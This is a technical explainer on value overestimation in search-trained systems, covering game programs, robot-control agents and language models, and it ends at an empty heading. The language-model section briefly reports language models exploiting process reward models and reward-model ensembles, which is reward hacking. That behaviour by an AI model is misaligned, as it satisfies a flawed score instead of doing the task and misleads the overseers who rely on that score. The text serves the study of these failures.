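AlphaZero combines the first two steps by searching before every move of its training games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies both methods as approximate policy iteration, in which each round improves the current policy by looking several moves ahead instead of one.

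Anthony and colleagues trained two networks to imitate an expert search in Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. One learned only which move the search selected, while the other learned what share of the search's 10,000 simulations went to each move. The networks predicted the selected move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win 57% of games between them. The simulation shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can trade accuracy in those positions for accuracy where the choice matters more. After training on more positions, the second network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. With the network guiding it, the search beat its unguided version 97% of the time.

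Distillation copies the search's mistakes as well. If the evaluator overrates the positions after a move, the search might give that move 40% of its visits even though the network gave it a probability of 10%. Training then raises the probability towards 40%, and the next search starts with the higher probability. Later searches will drop the move only if the evaluator's scores for those positions fall.

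### Training on the final result

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train AlphaZero's value estimate v and its move probabilities p(a) by minimizing

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the final result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), π(a) is the share of the search's visits that move a received, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The first term is lowest when v equals the average result of the games that passed through the position.

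Suppose the network scores a position at 0.6, but the program wins only four of every ten games from there and loses six. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is −0.2, so training on game results moves the score towards −0.2. Training on the search's own average instead would leave the score near 0.6 when the network makes the same error on all the following positions.

Training on game results tends to correct overrated positions but not underrated moves, because the search steers the game towards positions it rates highly. If a move is worth 0.5 but the search values it at −0.2, the program will play another move worth 0.1, and the results will confirm only the value of that other move. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root during training and picks moves in proportion to their visits, so a move that gets 8 of the 800 simulations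 is played about 1% of the time.

Final results are also noisy. In an even position without draws, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a single result has a standard deviation of 1, so it takes about 100 independent games to estimate the value to within 0.1. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. Anthony and colleagues estimated that they needed more than 100,000 independent games to train a value network without severe overfitting. That was too many to play with a full search at every move, so they had the apprentice play the games without search and trained the network on the results. Adding the value network made the expert much stronger, even though the network was trained to predict how a weaker player would do from each position.

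AlphaGo Zero also used game results to test each new network, which replaced the previous best only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. Such a test can reject a network that plays worse overall, but an error in a rare kind of position would hardly affect the result. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated a single network continuously.

### Putting estimates back into the target

An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so waiting for the final score is impractical. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, needs only part of the episode. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define its target for Atari as

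zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

where the u terms are observed rewards and ν is the value that the search computed n steps later. This is a bootstrapped target, because ν comes from the program's own estimates. In board games, MuZero still trains on the final result.

As in planning over a few steps, most of the target comes from the estimate. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, steady rewards and n = 5, the observed rewards make up only 1.5% of the target. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, one full round of training would remove 1.5% of the error. Halving the error would take about 46 rounds, even if no new errors appeared.

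MuZero's search also uses real results less than AlphaZero's does. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the result under the rules. MuZero's search doesn't have the rules, so it uses the network's value there and can even continue past the end of the game.

Another technique, Reanalyse, reuses stored games. The program keeps the old observations and actions but reruns the search with the current network to produce new policy and value targets (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The new targets may be better because the network has improved, but reanalysing a game adds no rewards to those the program collected when it first played.

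Old games raise a second problem because their rewards came from an older policy. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, note that this doesn't affect the policy target, which depends only on the current search from the stored state. However, it can distort a value target that includes several old rewards. They compared two value targets on 57 Atari games, with 99.5% of targets coming from stored data. The first added five observed rewards to an estimate from a separate copy of the network, and the second was the search value alone. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, the median score was 126.6% with the observed rewards and 115.3% without them. They suspect that relying on estimates too early introduces more bias than using rewards from an outdated policy.

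EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for small amounts of data, relies less on observed rewards and more on search. When data are scarce, the program has to reuse games from much weaker policies. The rewards in those games reflect a policy it no longer follows, so counting more of them does not always improve the target. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) therefore counts fewer observed rewards and runs a new search from the state where they stop, which doubles the computation needed for reanalysis. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, can use the average over the search's simulated trajectories as a target, with no observed rewards. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which builds on EfficientZero V2, warns that model errors can make this average inaccurate early in training or when the data are old, so it combines the average with a target based on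 several observed rewards. In the tests reported by *EfficientZero V2* (2024), a mixed target did better on most tasks than a target with several observed rewards alone.

### How overestimation compounds

In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz described how overestimation can build up when a program trains on the maximum of its own estimates. Suppose every state has four actions, there are no rewards, and every state is worth 0. The evaluator's scores for the four successor states have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the highest score averages 0.103. The program takes γ times the highest score as the target for the current state. Training then fits the targets on average and adds fresh errors of the same size. If the average bias before a round is b, the bias after it is

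γ(b + 0.103)

With γ = 0.9 and an evaluator that starts unbiased, the bias is 0.09 after one round, 0.18 after two and 0.60 after ten. It settles at 0.9 × 0.103 / (1 − 0.9), or about 0.93, which is nine times the overestimation in a single choice.

A bias shared by every state wouldn't change the program's choices, but this bias grows with the number of available actions. In a part of the environment where every state has 18 actions, the highest score averages 0.182 and the bias settles at 1.64. A program choosing between the two parts would prefer the one with more actions by about 0.7, although both are worth 0.

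Using observed rewards in the targets slows the build-up of bias. The table shows the value at which the bias settles with four actions when each target includes n observed rewards followed by the highest estimate.

| Observed rewards in the target | Final bias, γ = 0.9 | Final bias, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| All, to the end of the episode | 0 | 0 |

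In the last row, the target is the observed outcome, which averages 0 regardless of what the evaluator predicted, so one round of training removes any existing bias. The highest of four scores is still too high by 0.103 when the program compares actions, but the next target no longer includes this overestimation.

The example exaggerates the effect for programs like MuZero. Their search value is an average weighted by visits, which adds less bias per round than a maximum. Real training errors also persist between rounds instead of being drawn anew each time, so the maximum may keep coming from a state that the network tends to overrate.

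### Four value targets compared

Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, compare four targets for programs that know the rules of the game:

| Target | Value assigned to a position |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Final result of the training game |
| Soft-Z | Average value of the search from that position |
| A0C | Average value of the most-visited move in that search |
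| A0GB (greedy backups) | Value of the leaf at the end of the most-visited line |

They object to the AlphaZero target because training games include exploratory moves that the finished program won't play, so the results measure the wrong policy. They demonstrate this on a row of eight squares. On each square, the player can step right, leave on one side for a reward of 0, or leave on the other side for −1. Stepping right from the last square earns 0.1, so the best policy is to keep going right. But if the player makes an exploratory move 5% of the time, leaving on either side with equal probability, it reaches the end in only 66% of games and earns −0.10 on average, so leaving immediately for 0 looks better.

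After 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move, only the program with greedy backups preferred to go right on every square. It had visited a square near the end 540 times, compared with 14 times for the program with the AlphaZero target.

The difference was smaller in two real board games, Connect Four and a 6×6 version of Breakthrough. The three bootstrapped targets all led to faster learning and stronger final play than the AlphaZero target, but they performed similarly to one another. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that noise in the target may matter more in these games than bias from exploration. The AlphaZero target is the result of a single game, so it is noisier than a soft-Z target, which averages over a whole search.

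These experiments don't show that a program can learn without real results, because a search that knows the rules gets the true result whenever it reaches the end of a game, which can happen fairly often in games this short. The search averages that result into the target for an earlier position, and later rounds spread it further back. In a longer game, many targets would contain only the network's estimates until this process had run for some time.

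Greedy backups also carry their own risk, because the target is a single score from the end of a line that the search chose partly for its high scores, and any error in that score isn't averaged out. Willemsen and colleagues leave open whether the winner's curse affects this target. Their board-game tests measured playing strength, which overestimation doesn't necessarily reduce.

### What it takes to correct an overrated state

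Training can lower an inflated score if the program visits the overrated state, the training target includes real outcomes, and the network can represent the correct value.

Training games may seldom reach a position simply because it is rare. A position that comes up once in a million games would appear only about 44 times in AlphaZero's chess training. The search can also keep the program away from an overrated position. If the program overrates the opponent's reply to a good move, it will avoid the move, and no game will test the reply.

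A program that learns only from stored data cannot try actions and see what happens, but it can still perform well if the data are broad. In the 2021 experiments by Schrittwieser and colleagues, such a program matched or beat the policy that had produced the data in 44 of 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. On a pole-balancing task with only 40 recorded episodes, however, its score peaked at 594 during training and fell to 343 by the end. They attribute the drop to overfitting of the model and the value function. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) also identifies limited data coverage as a setting where the method may fail.

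Training targets can be misleading even when they include real outcomes. AlphaZero stops very long training games of chess and counts them as draws, so a winning position gets a target of 0 if the program doesn't win in time. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest reanalysing the highest-scoring episodes to learn faster from rare successes, but warn that this selection can bias the values when chance affects the results, because the program then trains mostly on an action's lucky outcomes.

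The network's input may also lack the information needed to distinguish an overrated state from a correctly scored one. For example, a chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's network receives a count of these moves as an input. MuZero's network receives only the board history, which Schrittwieser and colleagues lengthened from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

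With the shorter history, a won position and one about to become a draw could give the network identical input. If 90% of such positions are wins and 10% are draws, the best single score is 0.9, which overrates the draws no matter how many games the program plays. If the search then leads the program into the drawn positions more often, until they make up half the total, training lowers the score to 0.5. The network still overrates the draws and now badly underrates the wins.

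## Whether search-trained systems correct or keep their errors

Programs that search while they train correct many of their evaluators' errors, and self-play game programs have become very strong this way. But some errors remain after millions of training steps. In robot control and in Go, researchers have traced such errors to states that the search rarely visits, where no real outcome contradicts the evaluator's score.

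### Searching from the start of training

Training on game results tends to correct a program's overestimates of positions it actually plays. The strength of self-play programs therefore suggests that their evaluators are accurate in positions that strong programs usually reach, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy in positions they avoid.

Atari games allow a more direct comparison. Hallak and colleagues found that search often hurt agents that had already finished training. They also trained new agents that searched from the start, using DQN, an older and simpler algorithm than Rainbow. These agents chose every action with a plain exhaustive search, without the correction that the finished agents needed. Each run lasted two days on the same hardware. The DQN and Rainbow columns give published scores for agents without search, at the number of training steps that DQN without search completes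 in two days.

| Game | DQN | Rainbow | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 1,594 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 327 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 3,600 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 2,162 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 641,235 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

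Searching four steps deep beat searching one step deep in all five games, and it beat Rainbow in four of them. Hallak and colleagues say the score improved monotonically with depth, but it fell at depth 3 in Breakout and at depth 4 in Video Pinball.

An agent that searches during training can correct its evaluator's errors in the same way, because it visits the states that its search overrates. The finished agents couldn't correct such errors because their evaluators no longer changed.

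But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better value estimates. The search looked ahead with an exact emulator, which DQN and Rainbow don't do, so some of the advantage comes from knowing the next few rewards. In some runs the training target may also have come from the search tree, because Hallak and colleagues treated that choice as a setting to tune.

### Data from the search, targets from the policy

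Searching during training made a strong robot-control agent worse. Chang and colleagues started with MR.Q, which learns to predict the effects of its actions only to help it represent states, and which chooses its actions with a policy network. When they had a three-step search choose the actions instead, the average score on five simulated robots from the Gym collection fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the level of TD3, an older algorithm. On the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated tasks, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

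TD-MPC2, a similar agent designed for search, predicted outcomes about as accurately as MR.Q, and search improved its score on 11 of 12 Control Suite tasks, so poor predictions don't explain MR.Q's drop. With search, MR.Q's value function overestimated the actual return in nearly every environment. Search improved MR.Q's score on only one of the five Gym robots, Ant, where the overestimation was lowest.

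Chang and colleagues attribute the overestimation to a mismatch in the value target. Both agents train their value functions towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy network would take there. The search chose the actions in the recorded data, but the target depends on an action chosen by the policy network, which the agent may never have tried.

For example, suppose that in state s′ the search always takes an action worth 5, which the value function scores correctly. The policy network selects another action, worth 3 but scored at 8. The target for the previous step uses the policy network's action, so with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward it is 7.92, although the agent will collect only 4.95. If a three-step search reveals that the second action earns little, the agent will keep avoiding it, and the data will never include an outcome that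 lowers the score of 8. Meanwhile, the inflated target spreads to earlier states.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a graph of six states, two of them final. A planner that starts on the left and looks one step ahead always reaches the better final state, so it never corrects its overestimate of the other one. When it later starts on the right, it goes to the overrated state. A policy that simply followed the highest value would have gone there immediately and corrected the error.

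They also measured overestimation in TD-MPC2 by comparing its value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes of its policy network. The estimates were too high by 15% on a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions, 231% on a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% on a running humanoid with hands, which has 61. These figures are for the policy network. Chang and colleagues measured overestimation mostly for the search that controls the robot, and found it there too.

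Computing the target with a search would remove the mismatch between search and policy, but a training step with a batch of 256 examples would then need 256 searches. Training on real experience isn't enough to remove it, because MR.Q's value function already learns from recorded steps. *Q-Learning With World Models* reports that search during data collection made learning more efficient when the policy and value function trained only on real steps. That method avoids errors from imagined training data, which is a different problem from the mismatch.

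### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues' remedy, MRS.Q, adds search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates whenever it evaluates an action from the policy network, both in training targets and when scoring the end of a plan.

Taking the minimum of the ten value functions' estimates lowers an action's score more when the estimates disagree more. If their errors are independent and normal, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. This lowers the score by 0.15 for a familiar action, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and by 1.54 for an unfamiliar action, where the standard deviation is 1. With only two value functions, the unfamiliar action's score would fall by 0.56. Taking the minimum does not remove an error that all ten share.

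MRS.Q scored 1.54 on Gym, slightly above MR.Q without search. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, it scored 0.58 when the robot had hands, compared with 0.31 for MR.Q. Reducing its ten value functions to two lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the tasks with hands, while increasing them to 20 changed no benchmark score by more than 0.05. Scoring plans by the average of the ten, while still using the minimum in training targets, lowered the score by 0.33 on Gym and by 0.19 on the tasks with hands, so guarding against the evaluator's errors only during training was not enough.

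The minimum made little difference on the Control Suite, where MRS.Q scored 0.81, still below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without search. Chang and colleagues suggest that the suite's smooth, frequent rewards and fixed-length episodes make overestimation less harmful.

### Pulling the policy towards the search

The other remedy brings the policy network's actions closer to those the search chooses, so that the value target uses actions that appear in the data. Three methods built on TD-MPC2 do this in different ways.

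Lin and colleagues' TD-M(PC)² stores the distribution of actions that the planner settled on at each step. The policy network then learns to maximize

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

where μ is the stored distribution. The first term favours actions with high values, and the second keeps the policy varied. The third penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. This brought value estimates closer to the actual returns on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured TD-MPC2's error, and it more than doubled the average score on HumanoidBench. A version that only imitated the planner, without maximizing value at all, did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it. Most of the benefit there probably came from staying close to the data.

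*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, in which the policy network learns entirely by imitating the planner, as the apprentice does in expert iteration. In TD-MPC2, the policy network performed much worse than the planner on difficult tasks such as making a humanoid run. A value function trained on that weak policy gave inaccurate estimates of what the planner could achieve from the end of a plan. BMPC also refreshes old imitation targets with Reanalyse, but only for 0.8% of training samples, compared with 99% or more in earlier methods.

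The third system, BOOM (*Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*, 2025), combines value maximization with imitation of the planner, and the imitation gives more weight to actions that the value function scores highly. An overrated action can therefore also get too much weight in the imitation.

Chang and colleagues compared all these agents after a million steps of training:

| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
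|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

They conclude that imitating the search isn't enough, probably because its choices change much faster during training than the policy network's. But MRS.Q also started from a different agent, MR.Q, which was already far ahead on Gym without any search. A fairer test applies both remedies to TD-MPC2, and there neither is better on every group of tasks. Taking the minimum of ten value functions raised TD-MPC2's scores by 0.07, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.11. That would put it at about 0.33 on the tasks with hands, below TD-M(PC)² and BMPC, but at 0.60 on the tasks without hands, above all three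 rivals.

Search also raised plain MR.Q's score on the tasks with hands, from 0.31 to 0.38. Better actions can sometimes outweigh worse value estimates.

### Plans that the robot never carries out

Planning again from stored states can introduce errors of its own. The robot never executes the new plans, so if a plan exploits an error in the model or value function, the policy network may learn from it without any real outcome to correct it. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, point out this weakness in BMPC and add a penalty for uncertain plans. When their agent replans a stored state, it maximizes

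estimated return − β · (standard error of the estimate)

The standard error comes from eight estimates, one for each pairing of four models with two value functions. With β = 10, the penalty is about 3.5 times the estimates' standard deviation. The formula treats the estimates as independent, but several share a model or a value function, so it understates the uncertainty.

The penalty helped only on tasks where a fall or another failure can end the episode early, so Evers and colleagues restrict it to those tasks. Chang and colleagues likewise found that taking the minimum helped most on high-dimensional tasks that can end early. Overestimation may do more harm when episodes can end early, because one bad action can forfeit all the remaining reward.

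*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) tests whether more evidence from real episodes helps, using PL-MPC, an extension of TD-M(PC)². PL-MPC's value targets include up to three rewards before the first estimate, using observed rewards where the stored sequence contains them. The method lowers the value at the end of a plan when the value functions disagree. It also makes the policy network imitate actions from high-scoring episodes more strongly, scoring each episode by its actual return rather than the value function.

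These changes raised the average return from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200, and PL-MPC did worse than TD-M(PC)² on five of the 13 humanoid tasks. Going back to one-step value targets lowered the average return to 186 on the balancing task but raised it to 530 on the hurdles task. Including more observed rewards in the target therefore doesn't reliably improve the result, although the increase on the hurdles task could be due to chance because each version had only three training runs.

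### A blind spot in Go

KataGo trains on the results of complete games, so its value targets don't have the mismatch found in these robot agents. But it still misjudged a type of position throughout years of self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attacking program won over 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly.

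Most of the adversary's wins involved a cyclic group, which is a set of connected stones that form a ring. KataGo rated such a group as safe even when the opponent was about to capture it. More search helped only a little. With ten million simulations per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Search can correct the rating once it reaches the capture. Before then, the network overrates most of the positions that search evaluates, so averaging their values doesn't remove the error.

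Self-play probably left the weakness in place because both players used the same network. One player would have had to try to capture a group that its own evaluator rated as safe, and its search gave little weight to such attempts. Few training games therefore included such a capture, and the results of the other games couldn't correct the evaluator's rating of these groups. A program trained specifically to beat KataGo learned from the games it won, so its training favored moves that led to these positions.

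Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made positions with cyclic groups to its training. The researchers also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, and they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They then trained new attackers against each version:

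| Version of KataGo | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| Original | over 97% |
| Extra training on hand-made positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against attackers | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The matches used different amounts of search, so the table isn't a ranking of the defences. Some defences stopped the attacks used in training, but the new attackers mostly won with other versions of the cyclic attack. The network had learned to handle the examples it saw without learning to judge cyclic groups in general. The vision transformer result also makes it unlikely that the convolutional network alone caused the weakness.

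### Checked answers and learned scores in language models

Language models have no opponent, but a training loop can check their answers. While developing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI (2025) tried an approach modelled on AlphaZero and abandoned it. The model split its answers into steps, and a value model guided Monte Carlo tree search over them. The resulting answers then trained both models for the next round.

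A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so the developers limited how many the search could explore from each step. This limit could trap the search among mediocre answers. The value model influenced every step, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough to keep improving the language model. They report that search with an already trained value model could still improve answers at test time.

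They also gave up on using process reward models in training. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to label reliably, and the language model learned to exploit the reward model. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have made training more complicated and required more computation. They instead used reinforcement learning in which a program checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. This raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70% without search.

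In *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), small language models solved mathematics problems by Monte Carlo tree search over four rounds, and each round's solutions trained the next round's models. Each step included Python code that had to run, and the search rated steps by how often they led to the correct final answer. A process model then learned which of two steps was better, rather than predicting an exact score. The paper reports that a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on the MATH benchmark, although the second figure also includes search at test time.

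Besides using a different check, rStar-Math dealt only with mathematics, used much smaller models than DeepSeek-AI did, and began with solutions from a larger model. Its success shows that the approach can work on problems with known answers. DeepSeek-AI reported one failed attempt, which doesn't rule out success in others.

Checking solutions independently of the verifier matters most when selecting training data. Suppose a search guided by a verifier returns ten solutions, of which seven are correct and three exploit the verifier's errors. If the program compares the final answers with an answer key, it trains on only the seven correct solutions. If it relies on the verifier, it trains on all ten, and the next model makes the same kinds of mistakes more often.

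Two other works from 2025 fit this explanation. *DeepSearch* added tree search to reinforcement learning with checked answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 63% accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, with less than a fifth of the computation used by longer training without search. *Stop Summation* trained language models on scores from a process reward model. When training added up the scores of all the steps, the models soon learned to exploit them and training collapsed. Counting only the lowest-scored remaining step made training more stable, and checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems reduced exploitation further.

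Checking answers against a key doesn't correct every error. Two mistakes can cancel and give the right number, so a flawed solution can still enter the training data. If the evaluator underrates the only good approach to a problem, the search may never complete a correct solution, so the program has no correct solution to learn from.

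## Correcting the scores before choosing

Training on real outcomes improves the evaluator. A planner can also leave the evaluator unchanged and adjust its scores before comparing them, as the Atari agents did with the Bellman-error correction. Smith and Winkler proposed a more general adjustment, which lowers high scores more when they are less reliable.

### Shrinking scores towards a prior

The planner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true value of an option before the planner sees its score. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and variance σᵥ², and the score S has an independent normal error with variance σₑ². Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value

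v̂ = m + h² (S − m), where h² = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

This is the same h² that gave the share of a high score reflecting true value. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjustment can reverse a choice:

| Option | Score | Standard deviation of error | h² | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

If every score is equally reliable, all of them shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. In the earlier example with 256 candidates, the top score of 4.00 shrinks to 2.00, the chosen option's actual average value, but the planner still makes the same choice.

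Shrinkage improves the choice when some scores are noisier than others. An earlier example had 100 options worth 1, scored with errors that had a standard deviation of 1, and 100 options worth 0, scored with errors that had a standard deviation of 2. The top scores in the two groups averaged 3.5 and 5.0, so the planner usually picked a worthless option. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for all 200 options, shrinkage reduces those top scores to about 1.1 and 0.8, and the planner almost always picks an option worth 1. This correction requires information about which scores are noisier, but not about which group is better.

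The adjustment removes the expected disappointment because of what each kind of estimate averages over. An unbiased score is right on average if the evaluator scores the same option many times. An adjusted score is right on average over all the true values that could lie behind the scores the planner has seen. The planner chooses by looking only at those scores, so its choice reveals nothing further about the errors:

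E[v_w | all scores] = v̂_w

This holds for any number of candidates, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if the prior or the error variances are wrong. Suppose the planner in the 256-candidate example uses a prior with a standard deviation of 2, when the correct value is 1. It multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it predicts 3.20 and gets 2.00. With only four candidates, it would predict 1.17 and get 0.73, so the error from a wrong prior grows with the number of candidates. A wrong prior can also change the choice. In the table, B would rank first if the prior's standard deviation were above about 2.2, or if its mean were above 0.8.

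### Where the prior comes from

The prior can be estimated from the options themselves. If the scores of many candidates have a variance of 2, for example, and their errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman notes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and an article he co-wrote a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior and the individual values together. For online experiments that companies use both to pick a treatment and to estimate its effect, Mudd (2025) and four co-authors give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

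Repeating a trained network's evaluation doesn't reveal the size of its error, so someone has to compare a sample of its scores with true outcomes.

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian remedy straightforward. Chris Smith, who had led the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts the remedy for organisations with long records of their estimates and the actual results. But nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most charitable programmes, and many of the causes that donors compare are new. Smith calls the remedy a wrong-way reduction, a term from David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions* for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is even harder to solve. The tidy problem in this case is finding the right prior.

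Chris Smith gives the example of a group of atheists who estimate the probability that an all-powerful god exists. Some might say 10%, others 1% or 0.001%. These are all low, but a decision model would treat them very differently, and none of the atheists could easily defend one figure over another. Giving every outcome the same probability doesn't solve this, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed adjusting estimates by intuition instead of by formula. Smith finds much of that sensible but wouldn't call it Bayesian, since anyone who could state a prior could also do the calculation. He would rather favour options that look good under several models.

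Defenders of the remedy reply that every method of choosing rests on unproven assumptions. Counting models doesn't avoid the curse either, because the option that looks good under the most models probably does so partly by luck. They also distinguish the curse from ordinary ignorance. The top estimate is predictably too high before the adjustment, but any error that remains afterwards has no predictable direction.

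That last reply is correct but guarantees little, because it holds for any prior, including a very bad one. Suppose a planner wants the coin that lands heads most often, and it knows one coin that does so 70% of the time. Ten other coins are all fair, but the planner's prior treats every frequency of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It flips each of these ten coins twice. Under its prior, a coin that lands heads both times has an expected frequency of 75%, so the planner prefers it to the 70% coin. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten lands heads twice, so the planner picks the best coin only 6% of the time, compared with 9% if it chose at random from all eleven. Without the flips, it would have expected 50% from each of the ten and chosen the 70% coin.

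Developers of a game program have an advantage over a donor, because they can play out thousands of positions and compare the results with the evaluator's scores. But this measures the evaluator's errors only in the kinds of positions they sampled. When a search reaches unfamiliar positions, the developers have to guess how reliable the scores are, and Chris Smith's objection applies again.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

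Another correction, the double estimator, needs no prior. It chooses the option with the highest score in one set and takes that option's value from a second, independent set. Even if the option was chosen because an error raised its first score, the error in its second score averages zero. Li and Lim's 1,000 further games served as the second set for their backup schedules.

The second score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value. Since no option is worth more than the best one, the second score is either right on average or too low as an estimate of the best available value. For example, suppose three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and each has two independent scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest first score averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value. The chosen option's second score averages 0.68, which is 0.32 below it, because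 the planner picks the best option only 73% of the time.

For a single decision, a double estimator corrects the reported value but not the choice, and splitting a fixed amount of data in two makes the choice worse. It is more useful in training, where overestimates compound. Hado van Hasselt introduced this use in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The program keeps two value functions and updates one at each step. The one being updated selects the next action, and the other supplies that action's value for the training target.

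In the earlier example of compounding, four equally good actions and a γ of 0.9 produced a bias that settled at 0.93. With two independent value functions, the bias would settle at 0. If the actions differed in value and each choice lost 0.02 on average, these losses would compound instead, and the estimates would settle 0.18 below the value of the best policy.

The method depends on the two evaluators making independent errors. If their errors for each option have a correlation of 0.5, half of the overestimation remains. Deep-learning versions often use an older copy of the same network as the second evaluator, so the two probably share many errors.

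### Ensembles and pessimism

A pessimistic planner with several evaluators lowers an option's score when the evaluators disagree about it. It can subtract a multiple of the spread from the average score, or use the lowest score, as MRS.Q does.

An earlier example shows how much this can help. One familiar option is worth 1 and is scored exactly. The unfamiliar options are all worth 0, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that the planner picks the familiar option. In the last two columns, half of the error variance is shared by all five evaluators.

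| Score used | 16 unfamiliar options, independent errors | 256 options, independent errors | 16 options, half shared | 256 options, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 6% | almost 0 | 6% | almost 0 |
| Average of five | 82% | 4% | 19% | almost 0 |
| Lowest of five | 99.8% | 97% | 79% | 2% |

If the evaluators' errors are independent, an unfamiliar option beats the familiar one only if all five overrate it by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 times. If the evaluators share half their error variance, this happens about once in 67 times. At that rate, a small search is unlikely to encounter such an option, but a large one probably will.

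Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles of reward models for language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods nearly eliminated the decline under best-of-n in experiments that used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because in some cases every reward model made the same kind of mistake. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same misleading rule, and their agreement then makes a wrong score look reliable.

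### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

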